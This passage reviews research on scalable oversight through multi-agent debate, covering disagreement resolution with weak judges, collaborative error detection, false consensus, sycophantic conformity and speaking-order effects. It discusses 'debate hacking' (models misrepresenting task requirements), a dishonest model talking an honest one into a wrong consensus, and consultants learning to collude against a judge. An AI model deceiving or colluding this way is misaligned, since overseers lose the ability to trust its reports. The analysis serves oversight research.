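Jiang and colleagues tested the protocol on 620 difficult questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. On each question, two models had given different answers without being assigned them, and exactly one was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker models.

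In the debates, each model defended its first answer for five rounds. In "double consultancy", each model argued for its answer over five turns without seeing the other's arguments, and the judge read both. The judge asked no questions in any version. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
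| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger model alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 21.3 points with GLM and Kimi, but by only 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judges did even better when they read two independent arguments. Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of model pair, judge and question set, and the lead was statistically significant in 8.

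Resolution's advantage over debate reversed with stronger judges. The researchers added GPT-4 as a judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair, then ranked the three judges on each question set by how well they did alone. On average, resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower with the other two. This fits the formula, since a stronger judge can use its skill in a debate but has little to decide once the consultants agree.

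Newer models have overtaken all of these. In Sedoc and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro got nearly all of GPQA's hardest questions right. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems, which would need harder questions to disagree as often.

### How much of the result was oversight

Debate was a weak baseline in this experiment. Each dispute had one right and one wrong answer, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50% on average, slightly more than the 49.2% for debate. Resolution therefore beat a form of debate that did not help these judges choose.

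Debate did better in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where it helped the human judges, and the verdicts they gave with high confidence afterwards were more reliable. A supervisor might accept those verdicts and send the rest for further checking. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' tests could agree with a solution from the start, but a model in Jiang and colleagues' debates had to keep defending its first answer even if its opponent's argument was plainly better, which may have made the transcripts harder to judge.

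A second problem is that the stronger model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time without any discussion. Anyone who knew which model was stronger could have done slightly better than the protocol by choosing that model's answer. The worst case was Humanity's Last Exam, where Claude was right in 63.6% of its disputes with GPT-4o. After they discussed the questions, the judges' accuracy was 38.6% and 37.5%.

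However, the researchers partly addressed this objection in another test. They dropped questions at random until each model in a pair was right about half the time, so that always following one model would score about 50%. Across the 12 combinations, resolution averaged 58.8% and debate 42.4%. Discussion between these models therefore seems to favor correct answers, though not on Humanity's Last Exam with GPT-4o and Claude, where resolution scored about 35%.

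The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rarely affected the outcome. It accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which the consultants agreed, and only 12 disputes reached it unresolved. Based on its accuracy scores, it gave a wrong verdict in 229 of the 619 completed disputes. Even if it got all 12 unresolved disputes wrong and the two shared answers it rejected were correct, it must have accepted a shared wrong answer in at least 215 disputes, more than a third of the total.

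A program that accepted every answer the two models agreed on would have done almost as well as this judge. The experiment is decent evidence that two models can resolve some of their disagreements, but it doesn't show much about whether a weak judge can supervise them.

The result also doesn't show that looking for a crux caused the gain. Unlike the debaters, the consultants could change their answers, had to list conflicts, and gave the judge a final position instead of a long argument. Any of these differences could explain the gain. A useful comparison would let the models change their answers without asking them to list conflicts.

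### A lemma about confidence

Jiang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer resolution. Under their third theorem, resolution does at least as well as debate when the judge is weak enough and the consultants are "reasonably calibrated". The proof depends on a lemma that fails when a consultant is confidently wrong.

Let p be the consultant's confidence that the correct answer is right. Let Z be 1 if the consultant chooses that answer and 0 if it chooses the wrong one. The consultant chooses the correct answer whenever p is at least ½. Its calibration score, β, is the average of (Z − p)², and a lower score is better. According to the lemma, the probability of a wrong choice is at most 4β.

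A consultant that is certain of the wrong answer has confidence 0 in the correct one, so p = 0. It chooses the wrong answer, so Z = 0. Its score is (0 − 0)² = 0, which is perfect. The lemma therefore implies that this consultant is never wrong, although it is always wrong.

The proof in the paper's appendix instead bounds the probability that the consultant chooses against its own belief, which can't happen under the lemma's decision rule. But the proof of the theorem uses this as a bound on the probability of a wrong answer, and from it derives that both consultants will be right with probability at least 1 − 8β.

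The lemma works if the score measures confidence in the truth, as the average of (1 − p)². A wrong choice requires p to be below ½, which makes (1 − p)² greater than ¼. The probability of a wrong choice is therefore less than four times the new score, unless both are zero. But the theorem now needs a much stronger condition, because its bound beats a coin toss only if the new score is below 1/16. A consultant whose confidence never varied would have to be more than 75% confident in the correct answer, and assuming this is close to assuming the theorem's conclusion.

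Another score in the experiment compared a consultant's stated confidence in its current answer with whether that answer was right. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as 0.75, "medium" as 0.5 and "low" as 0.25. Scores were about 0.1 when consultants kept or adopted the right answer, and about 0.5 when they kept or adopted the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that better calibration leads consultants to the truth.

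A simpler explanation is that the consultants usually claimed high confidence. A consultant that always answered "high" would score (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 when right and 0.75² = 0.5625 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored between 0.068 and 0.075 when right, and between 0.536 and 0.549 when wrong. If its confidence was nearly the same whether it was right or wrong, that confidence would have been of little use to a judge.

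### Collaborative debate for finding errors

Cooperation also did better than competition in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025). Two models had to decide whether a GPT-4 response contained a mistake. The responses included math problems written to meet given requirements and checks of factual claims.

In the competitive version, the models defended opposite verdicts. In the collaborative version, each model had to supply what the other had missed, quote its evidence, name one way its own claim might be wrong, and state its confidence. Software checked that the quotations were genuine. After two rounds, a judge gave the verdict.

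The judge was the same model as the first debater, so the experiment had no weaker supervisor. Strictly speaking, it tested cooperation between models, not scalable oversight.

The main measure, F2, combines precision (P), the share of flagged responses that contain errors, with recall (R), the share of faulty responses that the system flags. The formula is F2 = 5PR / (4P + R), which gives more weight to recall. The table shows average scores out of 100. In the "random choice" column, the system accepts the two models' verdict if they agree and otherwise picks one of their verdicts at random.

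| First model (also judge) | Second model | Better model alone | Random choice | Competitive | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 81.5 | 57.3 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B | 81.7 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 24.9 | 82.1 |
| QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.1 | 72.3 | 45.8 | 81.3 |

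Collaboration beat competition with every pair of models. Its advantage over the better model in each pair working alone was much smaller, and with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 it disappeared. The choice of judge also strongly affected competitive scores. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama, the competitive score was 57.3 when GPT-4o-mini judged and 80.2 when Llama did, while the collaborative score hardly changed. Some of the largest gaps between collaboration and competition may therefore be due more to a poor judge than to competition itself.

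High F2 scores can also be misleading when many responses contain errors. If 60 of 100 responses are faulty, a system that flags all 100 has 60% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F2 score of 88.2. On F1, which weights precision and recall equally, GPT-4o-mini and Llama together scored 76.3, compared with 74.9 for GPT-4o-mini alone and about 92 for people. Part of the improvement in F2 may have come from flagging more responses rather than identifying faulty ones more accurately.

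Chen and colleagues attribute the failures of competition to "debate hacking", in which debaters misread the task in their own favor, made overconfident claims or turned to side issues. In one dispute over a math problem, a debater misrepresented the requirements by telling the judge that "including the cost of the scooter is unnecessary".

### What happens if a party is dishonest

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for collaboration. If competing debaters can argue equally well whatever the truth is, the judge learns nothing from their arguments. Collaborators, by definition, try to give the judge new information about the right answer, so an ideal judge can only gain from listening.

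This compares dishonest competitors with honest collaborators, so it doesn't show that dishonest models would become honest if told to collaborate. It also assumes that refuting a lie is no easier than telling one, which contradicts the claim on which Irving and colleagues based debate.

Jiang and colleagues assume that consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Resolution seems more vulnerable than debate to a dishonest model, though they say the two would be "similarly vulnerable". In a debate, an honest opponent has to keep arguing for the right answer, so the judge at least hears it. In Disagreement Resolution, a dishonest consultant can persuade the honest one to give up, and the judge then sees only agreement.

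Suppose agent A falsely claims that last week's test restored the database at 400 GB an hour, which would bring the full restore down to 3 hours. Under Disagreement Resolution, B might list the speed as a conflict, decide that A has the stronger evidence and switch to "migrate", leaving nobody to object. In a debate, B would have a reason to demand the test log. The Socratic protocol is somewhere in between, since B can concede but can also ask for the log first. Requiring B to see the evidence before conceding a factual point would be safer.

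Both studies used prompts without training the models, and prompts may have limited influence. When Jiang and colleagues told one consultant at a time either to seek agreement or to resist it, the number of correct verdicts on GPQA stayed between 84 and 86 out of 126. Training could change the models much more.

If developers rewarded both consultants whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, the consultants could learn to collude. Irving and colleagues made debate a contest to avoid this. Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding each message for how much information it adds about the right answer. Measuring that requires knowing the answer, so developers would have to train on questions they can already check and hope that the models stay honest on the ones they can't.

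## When agents agree on the wrong answer

Most protocols stop when the agents agree, even on a wrong answer (a false consensus). In Jiang and colleagues' test of Disagreement Resolution, GPT-4o-mini approved a shared wrong answer in more than a third of disputes. The value of agreement depends mostly on whether the agents reached it independently.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose two agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They disagree the other 42% of the time. When they agree, they are right with probability 0.49 / 0.58, or 84.5%.

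If their errors have a correlation of r, both of those probabilities rise by 0.21r:

| Correlation (r) | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.090 | 0.420 | 84.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.532 | 0.132 | 0.336 | 80.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.595 | 0.195 | 0.210 | 75.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.658 | 0.258 | 0.084 | 71.8% |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 | 70.0% |

Copying has the same effect. If the second agent copies the first half the time and otherwise answers independently, the row for 0.5 applies. If it always copies, their agreement provides no evidence beyond the first agent's answer. Agents can also share errors without communicating, as when copies of one model make the same self-consistent error.

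Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. If there are three equally likely wrong answers, two independent agents that are each right 70% of the time pick the same wrong one with probability 0.03, so they are right 94% of the time when they agree. Having more possible wrong answers doesn't help if both agents have read the same mistaken document.

Suppose the two independent agents discuss every disagreement until one gives way, so they always end up agreeing. If chance decides which one gives way, they are right 70% of the time (0.49 + 0.42/2), the same as one agent alone. If the agent with the right answer wins 80% of disputes, they are right 82.6% of the time. Dialogue adds accuracy only to the extent that the right agent wins more than half of the disputes.

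Agents that agreed from the start were right 84.5% of the time, while those that agreed after a dispute were right 50% or 80% of the time. Because the final answers are unanimous in both cases, the log should include the agents' private first answers so that the authority can tell the cases apart.

### Why talking may not help

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that exchanging answers does not, on average, make an agent more likely to be right. In their model, an agent's belief works like a tally of votes. Each time the agent sees a peer's answer, it adds one vote for that answer.

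Suppose an agent starts with 7 votes for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 70%. A peer with the same belief gives the right answer 70% of the time, which raises the agent's belief to 8/11, or 72.7%. The other 30% of the time, the peer gives the wrong answer, which lowers the agent's belief to 7/11, or 63.6%. The agent's expected belief after hearing the peer is therefore 0.7 × 72.7% + 0.3 × 63.6% = 70%, the same as before.

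Choi, Zhu and Li prove that an agent's expected belief stays the same from one round to the next, whatever the number of peers, so its beliefs form a martingale. An individual debate can still move the agent towards the truth or away from it.

They compared debate with a simple vote on seven sets of questions, using five copies of one model. These are the average percentages correct when every agent could read every other agent's answers:

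| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote on private first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Vote after 2 rounds of debate | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Vote after 3 rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Vote after 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

The calculation above suggests why debate did worse than the vote. A majority of five independent agents, each right 70% of the time, is right 83.7% of the time. If the agents copy one another until they all agree, the majority is right only as often as a single agent, even though no agent has become less accurate on average.

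Some results fit the theory less well. On arithmetic, the accuracy of the Qwen agents' vote fell from 99% to 67% after three rounds of debate. One agent alone scored 81%, so the debate probably made the individual agents less accurate. In contrast, Du and colleagues found that debate was much more accurate than a vote on arithmetic with an older model. Counting private first answers is still the best-tested remedy, since it was more accurate on average than counting the answers after debate for both models.

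The theorem's two main assumptions are that an agent's peers have, on average, the same belief as the agent, and that each answer counts as one vote regardless of the argument behind it. A good question breaks the second assumption. Once agent B has asked for the database's size and the restore speed, the calculation gives 6 hours no matter how many agents have said that a restore is quick.

In the model, evidence of this kind would give right answers more weight than wrong ones. If a right answer counted as three votes and a wrong answer as one, the agent's expected belief in the right answer after hearing one peer would rise from 70% to 72.9%. But persuasive wrong answers could gain weight in the same way.

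Choi, Zhu and Li tested an extreme version in which an agent could never abandon a right answer. After five rounds, the Qwen agents' average rose to 82.9%. This version requires an answer key, so the result shows only what would be possible if agents always recognized the right answer. They also tested two practical versions. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the majority, and in the other, they sometimes adopted the majority's answer. Both did better than ordinary debate, but neither beat the vote on the agents' first answers.

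*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, an October 2026 study that varied one feature of a team at a time, provides better evidence for bringing in new facts. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Retrieval would help a single agent too, so the result supports looking things up but doesn't show that questioning leads agents to retrieve documents.

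### How often agents conform

Language models tend toward sycophancy, agreeing with others at the expense of accuracy. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured its effects in teams of ten copies of one small model. The agents answered hard mathematics and science questions, then revised their answers twice after reading their peers' reasoning. In one control, each agent revised its answer without seeing the others' answers. In another, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems.

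Agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. Peers' reasoning also disrupted up to 70.0% of previously correct answers, depending on the model and task. Conformity was already high when each agent read only two peers.

Private revision was at least as accurate as debate, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). This comparison directly tests a remedy, at least for small models without assigned roles. Voting could also discard a right answer that at least one agent had given, which lowered accuracy by up to 32.3 percentage points. That figure overstates what a better protocol could recover, because with ten agents and four options, at least one agent will often be right by luck.

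In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, in teams of two or three. They looked at disputes where at least one agent started with the right answer, and counted how often the team failed to agree on it. They call this failure disagreement collapse, but their definition, unlike Jiang and colleagues', covers both cases where the agents settle on a wrong answer and cases where they never agree.

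With two agents and no judge, 80% to 86% of disputes about common-sense questions collapsed. The pairs scored between 81.0% and 83.7% overall, compared with 85.5% for Qwen alone. Adding a judge reduced collapse to between 36% and 41%, but the judge helped less than this drop suggests. A judge always picks an answer, and tossing a coin between the two first answers would fail only 50% of the time.

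Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini rate each agent's sycophancy from the transcript. Across teams, the ratings correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned right answers. This is weaker evidence that sycophancy causes this behavior than it seems, because the rating prompt defines sycophancy partly as changing an answer to match others without independent reasoning. An agent that drops a right answer for a peer's wrong one will therefore tend to score high by definition.

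*Not Just RLHF*, by Kumarappan and Mujoo, found the same pattern of conformity in base models from four families, before any training on human preferences. Such training can reward agreeable replies, but the paper concludes that it partly reduces the problem rather than causing it. Developers therefore can't count on removing conformity by changing that stage alone.

Agents may also defer to the user. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models a multiple-choice question and told them that the user believed a wrong answer. Each model said whether the user was correct, then read the others' replies and could change its answer over several rounds. Without further help, accuracy fell as the discussion went on.

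The researchers then told each model how its peers ranked for sycophancy, based on how often they had abandoned their own answers to agree with a user in earlier tests. This raised the accuracy of the final majority answer by 10.5 percentage points, and the gain carried over to 15 new subjects. The method is practical because calculating the rankings doesn't require knowing the right answers.

However, the user was wrong in every test, so anything that made the models more willing to disagree would have improved their scores. Without also testing users who are right, the researchers can't tell whether the rankings make agents better at judging when the user is wrong or just more likely to disagree. The experiment also measured agreement with the user, not with other agents, so it provides little evidence about teams that work without a user.

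### Assigned dissent and mixed teams

Yao and colleagues tested an obvious remedy for conformity, telling agents to disagree, and found that no pair did as well on common-sense questions as one Qwen agent working alone. They wrote prompts for eight levels of agreeableness, from a "troublemaker" told to reason independently to a "peacemaker" told to value harmony over accuracy, and tried every combination in pairs of agents. Two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9%, with the lowest score when both were peacemakers. A Qwen–Llama pair scored between 79.0% and 82.1%.

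Yao and colleagues recommend combining troublemakers and peacemakers, which did best in several settings, although the Qwen–Llama pair did best with two troublemakers. This advice is tentative, since the best of 45 or 81 combinations will look good partly by chance. Changing the judge's agreeableness made little difference.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) suggests that assigned dissent changes what agents say more than what they think. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and two other developers discussed 50 opinion questions, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. After each reply, a model reported how strongly it agreed with its peer and which answer it now chose.

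Models strongly agreed in 71% to 96% of replies when given friendly instructions, compared with 10% to 19% when given hostile ones. But they changed their answers in only 4% to 5% of turns whatever the instructions, and over a whole discussion they kept their first answer more than 92% of the time.

Qian then secretly told one model in each pair to oppose its peer's conclusion. The peer's next reply expressed mild disagreement in 76.0% of cases, compared with 25.7% in the ordinary discussions. But it changed its answer in only 7.7%, compared with 6.4% without the intervention. A protocol that measures dissent by counting objections could therefore record frequent disagreement even when no model reconsidered its answer.

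These stable answers seem to contradict the high rates of conformity in the earlier experiments. These models are newer, which may explain part of the difference, and a model may hold on to an opinion more firmly than to an uncertain calculation. Some of the pairs also agreed from the start, so they had little to change. Agents that rarely change their answers are less likely to reach a false consensus but also less likely to correct a mistake.

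Real concessions did occur. When a model strongly agreed with a peer that had pushed back, it changed its answer in all cases within the GPT-5.6 family and in 55% of cases in mixed teams, though each figure comes from 20 turns or fewer. In one example, the peer pointed out the ordinary reading of the question, which the model had not considered. Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools so that they have something new to tell each other, but did not test this.

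Using different model families is a separate remedy, but the evidence is mixed. In Qian's study, mixed teams disagreed more openly but changed their answers about as rarely as the other teams. In Yao and colleagues' tests without a judge, replacing one of three Qwen agents with Llama raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.0% on harder questions and from 85.6% to 85.9% on common-sense ones. Replacing one of two Qwen agents lowered accuracy on both sets of questions. Adding a second family can make the agents' errors less correlated, but if the added model is weaker, the team may still become less accurate overall.

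### What happens to a correct minority

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* followed teams through up to five rounds of discussion. On six kinds of questions, the initial majority was wrong in about 61% of runs and right in about 39%. Discussion corrected a third of the wrong majorities and lost about 9% of the right ones. This substantial improvement is evidence against the view that exchange never helps. But some teams had documents, calculators or supervisors, which Choi, Zhu and Li's theorem does not cover.

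The exception was ethics questions, where discussion corrected a wrong majority in 3.3% of runs and led a correct majority to a wrong answer in 12.3%. Agents in a correct minority failed to change the outcome in 28.8% of runs and succeeded in 1.9%.

The study also labelled the errors in 3,211 failed discussions. In a matched comparison, premature consensus appeared in 71% of failures and 20% of successes, while errors of reasoning were equally common in both (35%). Successful teams seem to make mistakes too but recover from them better. The size of the difference between failures and successes is uncertain because the prompt for labelling failures presupposed that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for successes did not reveal the outcome.

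The researchers recommend preserving minority answers and checking the evidence for them before the team finalizes its answer, but they did not test whether this improves accuracy. They also built a program that predicts premature consensus one round ahead from changes in the agents' answers and confidence. Its predictions were correct for 66% of discussions, while never giving a warning would have been correct for 56%. Nobody has tested whether acting on the warnings helps.

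A recorded minority view at least gives the authority something to check. In the database case, "B objects that nobody has tested the backup" is more useful than "two agents to one in favor of migrating." The authority should still judge the objection by its evidence, since a lone dissenter is often wrong.

### Disagreements with no agreed right answer

For some questions, nobody can check whether the agents have reached the truth. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave 1,000 personal dilemmas to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They took the dilemmas from a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing the posts that had divided commenters most. The models could blame the writer, the other people involved, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

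In one version, the models answered simultaneously, then read one another's verdicts and could revise their own. In the other, they took turns, so later models read earlier verdicts before giving their first. Each discussion lasted up to four rounds, and the prompt included an instruction not to change a verdict just to reach consensus.

GPT-4.1 seemed stubborn when the models answered simultaneously but compliant when they took turns. In the simultaneous format, it changed its first verdict in 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28.2% and 41.2%. In the turn-taking format, each time another model had already given a verdict in the same round, the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose that verdict rose by a factor of 9.2, compared with 5.2 for Gemini and about 1 for Claude.

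The order of speakers affected how easily the models agreed. Claude and GPT-4.1 gave the same first verdict 66% of the time when they answered simultaneously. When they took turns, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time if Claude spoke first, but only about 40% if GPT-4.1 did. When all three models took part, GPT-4.1 could steer more than 70% of dilemmas towards clearing the writer if it spoke first and Claude spoke last. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

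In discussions that reached consensus, the models also came to cite more of the same values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. They might have persuaded one another, or each might have adopted reasons to suit its new verdict. The researchers ran each experiment only once and used models that are now old, so repeating the experiments with newer models may give different figures. But the basic problem is likely to remain wherever later speakers hear earlier verdicts.

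Agreement alone therefore doesn't show that a protocol has resolved a conflict of value. If two planners rank safety above performance when one speaks first, but performance above safety when the other does, their ranking depends on speaking order rather than on which priority is right. An authority's title can influence the ranking in a similar way.

One safeguard, which none of these studies tested, would be to collect each agent's first verdict privately and then run the discussion in both orders. If the results differ, the conflict is unresolved and should go to a declared rule or a human. Even a verdict that is the same in both orders may reflect a bias the models share, so it can inform the decision but shouldn't replace it.

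### Scoring the deliberation

Researchers may still be able to assess a discussion when no answer key exists. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures that don't depend on the final answer. Each agent reports a stance from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in every round, and a language model rates the agent's reasoning from 0 to 1.

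- **Engagement** is the average change in stance per round, multiplied by the quality of the reasoning. An agent that moves by 3 points with reasoning rated 0.5 adds 1.5 to the total before averaging.
- **Responsiveness** measures how often agents move closer to the rest of the group's previous position, again giving more weight to well-reasoned changes.
- **Influence asymmetry** measures whether one agent causes most of the movement. It is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if a single agent has all of it.
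- **Balance** is high when disagreement shrinks gradually and low when it vanishes at once or keeps rising and falling.

The researchers tested the measures by telling agents to misbehave. Each measure fell most when an agent was told to commit the fault it was meant to detect. For example, telling an agent to dominate mainly lowered the measure of influence.

They then showed people pairs of discussions about city planning or politics and asked which was better. The average of the four measures matched people's choices 70% to 75% of the time, compared with 56% to 63% for a language model acting as judge, 51% to 57% for checking for consensus, and 50% for guessing. But people were instructed to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, so some of the match with those measures comes from the instructions.

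On 100 questions with known answers, the combined score correlated with correctness at 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus. When the initial majority was wrong, teams with high scores recovered 74% of the time and those with low scores 40%. This difference is also partly built into the score, because a team that starts out wrong can recover only if someone changes an answer, and changing answers raises the engagement score.

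Balance is hard to defend as a measure of factual disputes. Its formula is

balance = (1 − C_max / C_total) × (1 − V / (T − 2))

where C_total is how much the spread of opinions shrinks over the whole discussion, C_max is the largest drop in one round, V is the number of times the spread switches between shrinking and growing, and T is the number of rounds. Suppose B produces a test log showing that the restore took 6 hours, and every agent changes its answer at once. C_max then equals C_total, so balance is 0, the same as if everyone had copied the most confident speaker. A low score is a good reason to read the transcript, but the authority still has to look at what changed the agents' minds.
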